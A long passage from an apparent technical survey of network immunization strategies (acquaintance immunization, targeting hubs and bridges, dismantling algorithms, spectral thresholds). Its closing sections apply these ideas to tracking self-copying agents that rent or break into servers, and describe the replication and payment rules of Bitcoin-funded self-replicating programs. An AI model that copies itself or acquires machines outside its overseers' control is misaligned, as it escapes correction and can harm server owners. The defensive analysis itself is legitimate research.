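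Repeated exposure can even make the most exposed nodes the wrong ones to protect. Xing, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Leaky protection reveals three patterns in the relative advantages of vaccination strategies*, using data from a household survey. They built a contact network of 2,279 residents and simulated a respiratory infection after vaccinating half of them with a leaky vaccine. The vaccine went to the most exposed residents, the oldest, or a random selection. The researchers also varied the basic reproduction number R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune.

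At R₀ = 1 and with an 80 percent effective vaccine, vaccinating the most exposed residents lowered the share of people ever infected by 2.9 percentage points more than random vaccination did. At R₀ = 3 it did 1.6 points worse than random vaccination, although it still lowered the peak of the epidemic. The vaccine only delayed infection among the most exposed, while less exposed people, whom it could have protected for good, went unvaccinated. At very high values of R₀, nearly everyone was infected, so it made little difference who received the vaccine.

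These results come from one community, where residents averaged only about four links each and there was enough vaccine for half of them. When Xing and colleagues repeated the simulation on a Barabási–Albert network, vaccinating the most exposed also reduced the total number infected on average. Large hubs may therefore preserve the advantage of targeting, even when protection is leaky.

### Cure rates that rise with degree

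In *Halting viruses in scale-free networks*, Dezső and Barabási found that any bias towards curing hubs restores a threshold for SIS infections, which give no lasting immunity. This seems to conflict with the need for strong protection. They assumed that a node with k links recovers at a rate δ₀k^α, where δ₀ is a constant and α describes how well the defender finds and treats the hubs. If α is zero, all infected nodes have the same chance of a cure. If α is 0.5, a node with 100 links recovers at ten times the rate of a node with one. As α becomes very large, the policy approaches always curing the hubs.

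With the spreading rate λ measured relative to δ₀, the mean-field argument for the Barabási–Albert model gives

λc = αm^(α − 1)

which is positive whenever α is. For m = 3, the threshold is 0.29 at α = 0.5 and still 0.037 at α = 0.1. Simulations on a network of 10,000 nodes agreed closely with this curve. A stronger bias also required fewer cures, because fewer nodes were infected at any time. At λ = 0.75, random treatment used about 0.43 cures per node in each time step, and the number fell rapidly as α rose.

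A formula by Chen, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Allocation of Resources for Suppressing Epidemic Spreading on Networks*, explains why this agrees with the results on leaky protection. Let β be the infection rate along a link and μk the cure rate of nodes with k links. For any set of cure rates, the critical infection rate is

βc = ⟨k⟩/Σ[k²P(k)/μk]

Dividing a hub's term by its cure rate has the same effect on the threshold as multiplying it by 1 − e. Leaky protection multiplies every hub's term by the same factor. In an infinite network with γ of 3 or less, the sum of those terms is infinite, and a tenth of an infinite sum is still infinite, so the threshold stays at zero for every e below 1. But a cure rate proportional to k^α reduces the terms more as the degree rises. They become proportional to k^(2 − α)P(k), and their sum is finite if α is greater than 3 − γ.

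To achieve the same with leaky protection, the defender would have to make it leak less for nodes with more links. Matching α = 0.5 would require protection that is 90 percent effective for a node with 100 links and 99 percent effective for one with 10,000. The claim that any bias is enough also holds only for γ = 3, the exponent of the Barabási–Albert model. For γ = 2.5, by the same formula, α must be above 0.5.

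In a finite network, a constant leak can matter much less than the infinite case suggests. For example, a defender might protect every node with more than 30 links, the top 1 percent, in a Barabási–Albert network of a million nodes with m = 3. The formula by Wang and colleagues gives a threshold of 0.048 without protection, 0.12 with 90 percent effectiveness and 0.145 with perfect protection. Even with a trillion nodes, 90 percent effectiveness would give a threshold of nearly 0.10, because the threshold falls only with the logarithm of the network's size. The threshold falls faster when γ is lower, since larger networks then contain much larger hubs.

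### A fixed budget of cures

In Dezső and Barabási's model, a larger α makes almost every node recover faster, so part of the improvement comes from more total treatment. Chen and colleagues removed this effect by fixing the average cure rate. They proved that the threshold is highest when each node's cure rate is proportional to its degree, and that this maximum is 1/⟨k⟩, the threshold of a homogeneous network. In the 1,000-node network, this would raise the threshold from 0.0066 to 0.17 without increasing the average cure rate. The hubs would have to recover about 50 times as fast as the average node, and the small nodes would recover half as fast.

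Mathematicians reached a similar conclusion without the mean-field approximation. In *How to distribute antidote to control epidemics*, Borgs, Chayes and colleagues analysed cure rates proportional to either a node's degree or the number of its infected neighbours. According to a summary in *Awareness and Movement vs. the Spread of Epidemics* (2011), curing in proportion to degree needs a total amount of antidote that grows only in proportion to the number of nodes, provided that the average degree stays bounded. On a star, curing in proportion to the number of infected neighbours needs an amount that grows faster than the number of nodes.

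Curing hubs faster is the best use of a fixed budget only near the threshold. When Chen and colleagues minimised the number of infected nodes well above the threshold, the optimal policy treated hubs less than nodes with few connections, and in strong epidemics it didn't treat the largest hubs. A cured hub in a strong epidemic is reinfected almost at once, so treating other nodes reduces infection more. On a Barabási–Albert network of 1,000 nodes, cure rates proportional to degree left more nodes infected than equal rates did once the infection was strong. Leaky vaccination of the most exposed residents has the same problem.

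### Reinfection on networks with fixed links

The conclusion that a weak bias restores a threshold relies on the mean-field argument, and networks with fixed links may need a stronger bias. Suppose δ₀ is 1 and a hub has k neighbours with few links of their own. The hub recovers after about k^(−α) and infects about λk^(1 − α) neighbours in that time. Each of them reinfects the hub with a probability of roughly λ before recovering. The hub and its neighbours can therefore sustain the infection if λ²k^(1 − α) exceeds 1. For any α below 1, a large enough hub meets this condition at any spreading rate.

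The simulation by Dezső and Barabási could hardly have shown this. With 10,000 nodes and m = 3, the largest hub would have about 300 links. For α = 0.5, this rough calculation then gives a threshold of 0.24, close to the 0.29 from their formula. The two thresholds would differ clearly only in much larger networks.

Exact results for a related model support the concern. *Degree-penalized contact processes* (2023) analyses SIS infections that cross a link more slowly when the nodes at its ends have many links. If the rate is divided by the product of the two nodes' degrees raised to a power μ below 1/2, an infection on a random power-law network can still survive for a time that grows exponentially with the number of nodes. A stronger penalty can restore a finite threshold. *Collective versus hub activation of epidemic phases on networks* (2015) notes that this happens when an infected node's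 rate of infection along each link is divided by the node's full degree, so that hubs no longer spread the infection faster than other nodes.

Temporary immunity after recovery does not restore the threshold either. Physicists had expected it to, because a single hub and its neighbours soon lose the infection when they have such immunity. *Waning Immunity Fails to Restore a Positive Epidemic Threshold on Power-Law Networks* (He, Dhara and Mukherjee, 2026) proved that it does not for random networks with any γ above 2. A hub with many other hubs among its neighbours can keep the infection going, because some of those hubs are infected or susceptible while others are immune. The infection survives for a time that grows almost exponentially with the size of the network, at any positive spreading rate and however slowly the immunity wears off.

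## Finding hubs without a map: acquaintance immunization

Targeted immunization works only if the defender knows which nodes have the most links, and often nobody knows. No city has a list of who meets whom, and people disagree about what counts as a contact. *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham, 2003) proposed acquaintance immunization, which does not require this knowledge. The defender picks nodes at random, asks each for the name of a random neighbour, and immunizes the neighbour.

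### Why a random neighbour is often a hub

Acquaintance immunization relies on the fact that the node at the end of a random link has degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, which was also used to derive the epidemic threshold. In the 1,000-node network with 10 hubs, a random node is a hub 1 percent of the time, but the node at the end of a random link is a hub about 50 percent of the time. The defender doesn't need to count links, because a hub has more neighbours and so is more likely to be picked.

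Choosing a random neighbour of a random node differs slightly from choosing the node at the end of a random link, as Lee and Jo (2026) explain in their review *Friendship paradoxes in networks*. The average degree at the end of a random link is ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which depends only on the nodes' degrees, while the average degree of a random node's random neighbour also depends on which nodes are linked to each other. The two averages agree if links join nodes at random. If each pair of nodes in the 1,000-node network can have at most one link, almost all the neighbours of small nodes are hubs. The chosen neighbour is then a hub about 99 percent of the time, and the method works even better. But if every link joined two nodes of equal degree, the chosen neighbour would have no more links than the original node, and the method would be no better than random immunization.

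### From questions to immunized nodes

Suppose that the defender asks pN questions in a network of N nodes. The same node may get more than one question, so p can be larger than 1. Now take any node and one of its neighbours, which has k links. Each question goes to this neighbour with probability 1/N, and the neighbour then names the node with probability 1/k. The chance that it never names the node is

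(1 − 1/(Nk))^(pN) ≈ exp(−p/k)

Averaged over the possible degrees of the neighbour, this chance is

ν = Σ kP(k) exp(−p/k) / ⟨k⟩

A node with k links stays unimmunized only if none of its k neighbours names it. This has probability ν^k, where ν is the probability that a given neighbour does not name it. Because ν^k falls exponentially with k, hubs are rarely missed even when ν is close to 1.

The next step is to find how many questions stop an epidemic. Consider an infection that moves along a chain of nodes that are not immune. It enters a node of degree k through one link and can leave through any of the k − 1 others. Two things must be true for the chain to continue through this node. The k − 2 neighbours outside the chain must not have named the node, which has probability ν^(k − 2). The node must also not have named either of its two neighbours in the chain, which has probability exp(−2p/k).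 At the critical point, the average number of ways to continue is one:

Σ [k(k − 1)P(k)/⟨k⟩] ν^(k − 2) exp(−2p/k) = 1

Solving this numerically gives the critical number of questions per node, pc. The share of nodes that the defender immunizes is then

fc = 1 − Σ P(k)ν^k

with ν calculated at pc. This share is smaller than pc because different nodes often name the same neighbour. For an infection that crosses each link only with probability T, the 1 on the right of the critical condition becomes 1/T.

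In the 1,000-node network with freely mixing links, the condition gives a pc of about 0.145, so the defender asks 145 questions. This immunizes about 79 nodes, the 10 hubs and 69 small nodes, whereas random immunization would require immunizing about 993. For an infection with T = 0.05, 42 questions and 29 immunizations are enough, compared with about 870 random immunizations. Targeted immunization, which requires a map, needs at most 10. A defender without a map therefore immunizes more nodes, but still only a small share of the network.

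### Results for scale-free networks

For scale-free networks with γ between 2 and 3, Cohen and colleagues found that acquaintance immunization lowers fc from about 1 to about 0.25. Simulations on networks of a million nodes matched the calculation. The critical number of questions per node was 0.81 for γ = 2.5, 0.52 for γ = 3 and 0.28 for γ = 3.5. If each node names more than one neighbour, the defender can ask fewer nodes, and these figures drop to about 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2.

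The method also helped in networks whose nodes have fairly similar degrees, though there is less to gain. Cohen and colleagues also tested networks in which hubs tend to link to other hubs. They made these by rejecting many of the links between nodes of unequal degree. For example, a link between a node of degree 2 and one of degree 200 had a 69 percent chance of rejection. Acquaintance immunization remained effective on these networks.

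Immunizing only nodes that at least two others have named lowers fc further. After 145 questions in the 1,000-node network, a hub has been named about seven times on average and a small node 0.07 times. Requiring two nominations would therefore immunize only about three of the 69 small nodes. But the chance of missing at least one hub would rise from under 1 percent to about 6 percent, so the defender would have to ask more questions to be equally safe.

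A defender can also follow links for more than one step. Pastor-Satorras and colleagues describe a strategy that immunizes every node along a random walk through the network. The walk visits nodes in proportion to their degree, and the strategy is as effective as acquaintance immunization.

All these calculations assume perfect protection. If protection is leaky, the infection also passes through immunized nodes, and *Evaluation of vaccination strategies for SIR epidemics on random networks* (2016) explains why the derivation fails. The condition for the critical point requires the degrees of a node's neighbours to be independent. But an immunized node probably has a neighbour with few links, because such a neighbour is more likely than a hub to have named it, so the degrees of its neighbours are no longer independent.

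### Asking for a better-connected neighbour

*Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) changed the question put to each randomly chosen person. In one version, the person names a contact who has more contacts than they do. In another, they name a contact who has more contacts than a small cutoff. If there is no such contact, the defender immunizes nobody and asks someone else. In the 1,000-node network, the first version would immunize only hubs, because hubs are the only neighbours of a small node that have more links than it does.

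The tests of both versions used networks from an online community of about 10,000 members, linked by messages, guestbook entries, flirt requests or friendships, and a model network with γ = 2.5. With a cutoff of seven contacts, fc fell from about 0.26 to about 0.06, close to the result for targeted immunization. The exact cutoff mattered little, since a cutoff of four still kept fc below 0.10. Asking people for a better-connected contact worked less well than the cutoff but better than the original method, and that question is easier to answer than the cutoff question.

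The method can fail if the defender asks only for very well-connected contacts. When everyone named their best-connected contact, almost all named the same few hubs, and the giant component could survive however many people the defender asked. Setting a very high cutoff for the number of links also fails, because too few nodes exceed it. Immunizing the neighbours of hubs is also a mistake, because in many networks most of those neighbours have few links.

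### Field studies of named friends

Several field studies have tested whether named friends are more central than people chosen at random. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) followed a flu outbreak at Harvard College from September to December 2009. They recruited 319 undergraduates at random and 425 friends whom those students had named. The epidemic ran 13.9 days earlier among the friends (95 percent confidence interval, 9.9 to 16.6 days) when measured by medical staff's diagnoses, but only 3.2 days earlier when measured by symptoms that students reported themselves. The longer lead is based on fewer cases, because medical staff diagnosed flu in 8 percent of the students, while 32 percent reported having it.

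Students who considered themselves popular did not catch the flu significantly earlier, which supports asking people about their friends instead of about themselves. But *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* compared hubs, friends and random people in simulations, and found that the best group to monitor depended on the network, the disease and the purpose of the monitoring. For diseases that spread slowly, hubs gave the earliest warning.

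Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015), in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*, tried to spread the use of multivitamins and chlorine for purifying water in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. They gave one or both products to 5 percent of the villagers. For each product, they chose recipients at random in nine villages, chose the villagers whom the most people had named as contacts in another nine, and chose random friends of random villagers in nine more. Recipients also got tickets to give to other villagers, who could exchange them for the product at a local shop.

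| Recipients | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most-named villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |
| Named friends | 74.3% | 54.5% |

Targeting named friends therefore worked best for vitamins, but the choice of recipients made no significant difference for chlorine. The researchers suggest that popular villagers tend to know one another, so their tickets may have circulated in one part of the village. Chlorinating water also means changing a habit, and hearing about it from one friend may not be enough to make people do that.

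A larger trial, reported in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024), found a smaller advantage from choosing named friends. It covered 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. The researchers varied the share of households that received a 22-month health education programme, from none to all, and chose the households either at random or through named friends. They measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitudes and practices. Choosing named friends was more efficient for 34 of these, reducing the share of households that needed the programme by an average of 7.4 percent. Among households that did not receive the programme, where any benefit had to come through other people, the average reduction was about 1.5 percent.

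These studies tested whether an infection reaches named friends early and whether information or products spread well from them. They did not test whether immunizing named friends stops an epidemic. Monitoring works if friends are infected earlier on average, and a health campaign gains if its first recipients are somewhat better connected than average. In Kim and colleagues' trial, the named friends had 1.4 times as many nominations as random villagers. Stopping an epidemic is much harder, because a defender may have to immunize nearly every hub. In the 1,000-node network, immunizing nine of the 10 hubs leaves the SIS threshold at about 0.06, whether contacts mix freely or links are fixed. Immunizing all 10 raises it to about 0.50 with freely mixing contacts and at least 0.33 with fixed links.

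### Simulated epidemics on real contact data

The evidence on stopping epidemics comes from calculations and simulations, some of which use data on real contacts. Lee and Jo describe a simulation by Manzo and van de Rijt, based on a French survey of 2,029 people. Without immunization, 437 people were infected at the peak. Immunizing 10 people a day lowered the peak to 174 when they were chosen at random, 62 when they were random contacts of random people, and 16 when they were the best-connected people.

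Yang and colleagues found a smaller benefit in simulations on the networks of 75 Indian villages. Vaccinating random villagers reduced total infections by 32.3 percent, and vaccinating named contacts reduced them by a further 10.7 percent. Vaccinating the best-connected tenth of villagers cut infections by about two-thirds compared with random vaccination.

A nearly complete map therefore helps, but relying on a very incomplete one can work less well than using no map. Rosenblatt and colleagues deleted random nodes from the map that the defender used to choose whom to immunize. Choosing by degree was among the best strategies when few nodes were missing, but variants of acquaintance immunization did better once more than half were missing.

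### False answers

People may lie if their answers decide who gets a vaccine. Cohen and colleagues expected less manipulation with their method than with targeted immunization, because people gain nothing by exaggerating how many contacts they have. People also have a reason to name real contacts, since an unprotected contact could infect them. The defender can also leave a few named people unprotected and immunize a few random people directly. This reduces efficiency only slightly, protects privacy and makes the outcome harder to manipulate.

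These incentives disappear if whoever answers wants the infection to spread. The operator of an abusive account, for example, has good reason to hide a useful supplier or name an innocent one. A defender would therefore have to work from payment records, server logs and similar evidence.

### Tracing abusive accounts to their suppliers

Investigators can apply the same sampling idea to a market by taking a sample of abusive accounts, such as those self-copying agents used to rent servers, and tracing each one to the companies that supplied it. A supplier that serves many abusive accounts is likely to turn up early, just as a hub is likely to be named early. Researchers found the banks behind spam-advertised goods in a similar way, by making purchases and tracing the payments.

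If the sample is random and each account uses one supplier of a given kind, the chance that a trace finds a particular supplier equals that supplier's share of the abusive accounts. Twenty traces have a 99 percent chance of finding a supplier that serves a fifth of these accounts, but only an 18 percent chance of finding one that serves a hundredth. Finding the smaller supplier with 95 percent probability would take about 300 traces. The method can therefore find heavily used suppliers with few traces, but listing every supplier would take many more.

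Epidemiologists do something similar when they trace an infection back to its source. *The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020) shows that this favours hubs even more than acquaintance immunization does, because a hub is more likely both to catch the infection and to pass it on. The chance of reaching a node of degree k is roughly proportional to k²P(k). In the 1,000-node network with freely mixing links, about 99 percent of the sources would be hubs. Similarly, in networks of people and gatherings, tracing cases back tends to lead to large gatherings. Abusive accounts and their suppliers also form a network with two kinds of nodes. But a supplier does not need to be infected to serve an account, so only the weaker bias, in proportion to the number of accounts a supplier serves, can be assumed.

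However, finding the source does not prevent all the later cases. *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (2022) accepts that backward tracing tends to find hubs but argues that the original simulations exaggerated its benefits. They counted everyone further down the chain of infection as protected, although some could have caught the disease from someone else. Similarly, an agent that loses one supplier may find another.

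Investigators also could not infer from a supplier's heavy use that its checks are weak, and would have to examine those checks separately. Evtushenko and Kleinberg (2023) proved in *Node-based generalized friendship paradox fails* that the friendship paradox need not extend from the number of links to other characteristics, even ones almost perfectly correlated with it.

The biggest difference from acquaintance immunization is that Cohen and colleagues start from random nodes, while investigators can only start from accounts that someone has caught. Suppose two suppliers serve equally many abusive accounts, but one catches 10 percent of them and the other 1 percent. If investigators rely on the suppliers' own detection, the first will appear ten times as often in their sample, even though the second is safer for abusers. A supplier will not appear at all if nobody catches its abusive accounts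 or if agents have not yet needed it.

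## When the best-connected nodes are the wrong targets

A defender who follows links will reach the nodes with the most links, but those are not always the best nodes to immunize. A node's degree counts its links without regard to where they lead, so a router at the edge of the Internet can have a high degree even though losing it does little damage.

### A bridge between two clusters

An example network has 21 nodes. Ten of them form a wheel, with nine in a ring and a hub in the middle linked to all nine. Another ten form an identical wheel. The last node, the bridge, has just two links, one to a ring node in each wheel.

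Each hub has nine links. If a defender immunizes one hub, its ring keeps the other 20 nodes connected. Immunizing both hubs leaves 19 connected nodes. Immunizing the bridge splits the network into two halves, so an infection that starts in one place can reach at most ten nodes.

Betweenness centrality detects nodes like the bridge. It counts the pairs of other nodes whose shortest path runs through a given node. The bridge scores 100 because it lies on every path between the nodes of one wheel and the nodes of the other. Each hub scores about 78.

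Salathé and Jones (2010), in *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, simulated SIR epidemics on networks of dense communities with random links between them. As the communities became more sharply divided, a node's degree became a worse predictor of its betweenness, which is how often it lies on the shortest paths between other nodes. When communities were strong and vaccine was scarce, immunizing the nodes with the highest betweenness led to smaller outbreaks than immunizing those with the highest degree. A related measure that also counts longer paths did best overall, including on contact networks from five American universities.

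They also devised a way to look for bridges without a map. The defender follows a random path until it reaches a node that links to only one of the nodes already visited, since such a node probably belongs to a new community. This usually worked at least as well as acquaintance immunization. It did slightly worse when the communities were almost separate, because outbreaks then rarely left the community where they began, so immunizing bridges was useless.

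### Cutting the network into equal parts

Removing the best-connected nodes first tends to detach many tiny pieces, so the defender wastes doses cutting off nodes that pose little danger. *Finding a Better Immunization Strategy* (Chen, Paul and colleagues, 2008) proposed equal graph partitioning, which avoids this by dividing the network into pieces of about the same size. To keep any outbreak below a share F of the nodes, the defender needs about 1/F pieces.

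The algorithm first sorts the nodes into two groups and a set of separators between them. It then tries moving each separator into one of the groups, which may turn some of that node's neighbours into separators, and keeps the change if the set of separators shrinks. When no move shrinks the set further, it divides the groups in the same way until there are enough pieces. The defender then immunizes the separators.

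On computer-generated networks, partitioning took 30 to 50 percent fewer doses than plain degree targeting, but only 5 to 10 percent fewer than adaptive degree targeting, which recounts the remaining links after each removal. Partitioning did better on real networks, probably because they contain communities. On an Internet map of 20,556 autonomous systems, it needed about half as many doses as either kind of degree targeting. With the same number of doses, SIR outbreaks on several networks were five to ten times smaller than with plain degree targeting. The running time of partitioning grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes.

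However, the defender has to know the number of doses in advance. As *Inverse targeting* (2011) points out, the best nodes for dividing a network change with the number of doses, so a defender who receives more doses later may have given the earlier ones to the wrong nodes.

### Collective influence

Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, scored each node by its own links and those of nodes a few steps away. The collective influence of node i is

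CIℓ(i) = (ki − 1) Σ (kj − 1)

where the sum runs over all nodes j whose shortest path to i has exactly ℓ links. The defender removes the node with the highest score, recalculates the scores and repeats this until the giant component is gone. With ℓ = 0, the only node in the sum is i, and the method becomes adaptive degree targeting.

As in the percolation threshold, k − 1 is the number of onward links from a node reached along one of its k links. The giant component disappears when the number of paths that never immediately double back stops growing with path length. Each node removed is chosen to slow that growth as much as possible.

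The choice of ℓ can change the target. In the 21-node network with ℓ = 1, each hub scores 152 and the bridge scores 6. With ℓ = 2, each hub's score drops to 8, because the bridge is the only node two steps away. The two ring nodes next to the bridge now have the highest score, 45, and removing either of them also separates the wheels.

Morone and Makse tested the method on a network of Twitter users with ℓ = 5. Rankings by degree, adaptive degree and other measures left 30 to 70 percent of the network connected after the same number of removals that the method needed to destroy the giant component. They needed about 50 percent more removals to destroy it. Many of the hubs were linked to one another, so removing a second hub added little to removing the first. Some nodes with few links scored highly because hubs surrounded them, and Morone and Makse called these "weak nodes". If the defender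 removes a fixed fraction of the nodes between recalculations, the method's running time grows as N log N, where N is the number of nodes.

### Removing cycles

A network without cycles (closed loops of links) consists of trees, which are easy to break up. Removing at most one node in every C + 1 is enough to leave no piece with more than C nodes. *Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016) therefore starts by removing cycles. Its algorithm searches for the smallest set of nodes that includes at least one from every cycle, by repeatedly passing estimates of the number of removals needed along the links until the estimates settle. It then cuts the remaining trees into pieces. Finally, it puts back nodes that it did not need to remove, starting with those that would join the smallest pieces. This step matters in real networks, where many short cycles hold only a few nodes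 together.

On a random graph with 78,125 nodes and an average of 3.5 links per node, the cycle-removal algorithm removed 17.8 percent of the nodes to leave no connected piece larger than 1,000 nodes. Collective influence needed 20.6 percent, and the estimated minimum is 17.5 percent. On a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, cycle removal needed 3.4 percent and collective influence 5.6 percent. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method finds the minimum quickly in every case, but the core of the cycle-removal algorithm runs in time proportional to the number of links.

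Braunstein and colleagues also found that the value of removing a node depends on which others have already been removed. They ran the algorithm 1,000 times on the random graph and got sets of almost the same size, but two sets shared only 82 percent of their nodes on average. When they instead targeted the nodes that appeared most often across all the sets, they had to remove 20.1 percent of the network.

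They also disputed the importance of low-degree nodes. On a random graph with an average of six links per node, a ban on removing nodes with fewer than five links increased the number of removals needed by only 0.2 percent. Low-degree nodes may be good targets, but in such a network other nodes can be removed instead, while the bridge between the two wheels has far fewer substitutes.

### Learned removal orders and a test of 30 methods

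FINDER, a program from 2020, learns which nodes to remove instead of following a formula. In training, it removes nodes one at a time from artificial networks of 30 to 50 nodes and gets a reward for each drop in connectivity. It then applies the learned strategy to much larger networks.

Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *NetBreaker*, compared 30 methods, including FINDER, on 185 networks ranging from 14 nodes to 1.69 million. Each method removed nodes until the largest piece held at most 10 percent of the network. The table shows the median share of nodes that some of these methods removed, and how many networks each completed within the time and memory limits.

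| Method | Median share removed | Networks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 77.3% | 100% |
| Core position | 27.2% | 100% |
| Degree, counted once | 20.0% | 100% |
| Degree, recounted after each removal | 16.1% | 100% |
| FINDER | 15.3% | 100% |
| Collective influence | 13.7% | 95.1% |
| Cycle removal (Min-Sum) | 10.9% | 96.8% |
| CoreHD | 10.7% | 100% |
| Betweenness, recalculated after each removal | 10.3% | 67.0% |

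Each method's median covers only the networks it completed, which favors betweenness because it completed none with more than 100,000 nodes. CoreHD, a simple variant of degree targeting, ignores dead ends (branches that contain no cycles) and repeatedly removes the best-connected node from the rest. Its median running time was under two seconds. Much of the weakness of plain degree targeting therefore comes from using an outdated count that includes links to dead ends, and a defender with a complete map can correct this with little computation.

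FINDER did better than both kinds of degree targeting, but no learned method consistently beat the best older ones. In *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025), a newer program, MIND, had outperformed adaptive degree targeting on a range of biological and social networks, usually by 4 to 20 percent. In the test by Yang and colleagues, MIND removed a median of 14.7 percent of the nodes and completed 85 percent of the networks.

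Methods that need few removals in total can be a poor choice for a defender who may have to stop early. Min-Sum, for example, often detached a large part of the network with one removal near the end. In the median case, its most effective removal took 18 percent of all nodes out of the largest piece, compared with 5 percent for plain degree targeting.

### The spectral threshold

Breaking up a network prevents large SIR outbreaks, but an SIS infection can persist inside a piece. Whether it does depends on the link matrix A, in which the entry Aij is 1 if nodes i and j share a link and 0 otherwise. Let ρi be the probability that node i carries the infection. While the infection is rare,

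dρi/dt ≈ −ρi + λ Σ Aij ρj

where the sum runs over all nodes j. The infection grows if λ times the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, Λ₁, exceeds one. This gives the spectral threshold:

λc ≈ 1/Λ₁

In a connected network, Λ₁ describes how fast the number of walks along the links grows with each extra step. It equals k if every node has k links, and √n for a star whose hub has n neighbours. In the 1,000-node network with at most one link per pair, Λ₁ is about √(300 × 3) = 30, which gives the threshold of about 0.03 for fixed links. After a defender immunizes nine of the ten hubs, the last one still forms a star with a Λ₁ of about 17, so the threshold rises only to about 0.06.

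For power-law networks, *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* reports that Λ₁ is roughly the larger of two quantities, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ and the square root of the largest degree. When γ is below 2.5, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is larger, so the degree-based threshold is still a good approximation even if links are fixed. When γ is above 2.5, the threshold depends on the largest hub's degree.

Chatterjee and Durrett built on a 2005 result by Berger and colleagues about how long a hub can keep an infection alive in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions* (2009). If the spreading rate is λ, an infection that starts at the centre of a star with k neighbours will almost certainly last at least exp(λ²k/10) average infection periods, provided λ²k is large. For λ = 0.1 and 10,000 neighbours, that is about 22,000 periods. A large power-law network contains many such hubs, connected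 by short paths, so a hub that loses the infection can catch it again from another. Chatterjee and Durrett used this to prove that for any γ above 3, an SIS infection persists at every positive spreading rate, for a time that grows almost exponentially with the number of nodes.

Simulations in *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (2012) put a star's threshold closer to 1.5/√k than to 1/√k. An infection that can survive around a hub may also fail to spread further. *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013) found that at the star's own threshold, the infection stays with the hub and its neighbours.

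A defender who only breaks up the network could therefore miss a dangerous hub. A star has no cycles, so cycle removal that allows pieces of up to 1,000 nodes would leave a hub with 900 neighbours in place. An SIS infection could then persist around that hub at spreading rates above about 0.05. The infection can persist this way only if the links are fixed, because the hub has to meet the same neighbours again. Real contacts usually change quickly, so *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* considers the result of limited interest for human diseases.

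### Core position: good spreaders and good targets

Kitsak, Gallos and colleagues (2010), in *Identifying influential spreaders in complex networks*, argued that how close a node is to the network's core predicts how far an infection will spread from it better than its number of links does. To find the core, they removed all nodes with one link, then any nodes left with one link or none, repeating this until none remained. They then did the same for nodes with two links, three links and so on. A node's core index is the stage at which it is removed, and the nodes removed last form the innermost core.

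"Identification of influential spreaders in complex networks" reports simulations of SIR outbreaks from single nodes in four networks, which linked online friends, email contacts, hospital patients and film actors. Outbreaks from nodes with the same core index reached similar sizes, whatever the nodes' degrees. Outbreaks from nodes with the same degree varied widely in size, and many hubs at the periphery spread the infection poorly. Random rewiring removed this difference because it moved all the hubs into the core. When an outbreak began at many nodes at once, degree predicted spread better than core index, since core nodes tend to be close together and infect the same people.

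But a node that spreads an infection well is not necessarily a good one to immunize. Radicchi and Castellano (2016), in *Fundamental difference between superblockers and superspreaders in networks*, compared the best spreaders with the best nodes to remove on 51 real networks, using a model similar to SIR. The nodes whose removal best broke up a network were mostly different from those that started the largest outbreaks. Outbreaks that began at the best nodes to remove were often smaller than outbreaks that began at the same number of random nodes. This helps explain why removal by core position did worse than removal by degree in the test of 30 methods. Core nodes have many routes around them, so losing one changes little. In the 21-node network, the bridge has the lowest core index, 2, while every other node has 3.

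The core matters more to a defender facing an SIS infection. According to *Competing activation mechanisms in epidemics on networks* (2011), either the largest hub alone or the innermost core as a group sustains such an infection. *Robustness and fragility of the susceptible-infected-susceptible epidemic models on complex networks* (2018) finds that, in power-law networks, the core sustains it when γ is below 2.5 and hubs do when γ is between 2.5 and 3. The largest hub also begins to determine Λ₁ at γ = 2.5.

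### Links between groups and links that change

Before choosing a target, a defender needs to know how many links a node has, which groups of nodes it connects, and what other routes join those groups. Identifying the groups and routes takes a better map than counting links does. A defender can still recognize a hub with ten links if the map misses one of them. But if the map of the 21-node network omits a direct link between the two rings, immunizing the bridge leaves the other 20 nodes connected.

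All these methods also assume that no new links form while the defender removes nodes. Even recalculating after each removal accounts only for lost links. The assumption is reasonable for vaccination, since people don't look for new contacts because a friend is immune. But a customer who loses a supplier has good reason to look for another. In the 21-node network, one new link between the wheels would undo the effect of immunizing the bridge, and a defender who kept using the old map would miss it.

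## How self-copying agents obtain machines

A self-copying agent can either rent the machines it needs or break into them. When it rents, one company has to sell it the server and another may have to process the payment, and either can refuse. When it breaks in, it uses a machine the owner has already paid for, so it never deals with a seller. Researchers have used simple programs to test renting and language models to test breaking in.

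### Programs that rent their own servers

In *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money*, Dogariu and Pouwelse (2026) built programs that rent servers with Bitcoin and set up copies of themselves there. The programs follow fixed rules and contain no language model. Each one distributes freely licensed videos from its server and checks its finances every 12 hours. If it has less than 30 days of rent left, it pays for more. If it has plenty of money, it rents a server for a copy. If it has less than two days left, it sends its remaining Bitcoin to the richest copy it knows of and lets the lease expire.

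A server costs €98 for 30 days, so it is simplest to count a program's money in days of rent. For each copy, the parent pays for the first 30 days and hands over 40 percent of the Bitcoin it has left. If the parent starts with R days of rent, of which 30 are already paid for on its own server, it keeps

R − 30 − 0.4(R − 60) = 0.6R − 6

By default, a program makes a copy only if it would keep at least 90 days, which requires R to be at least 160.

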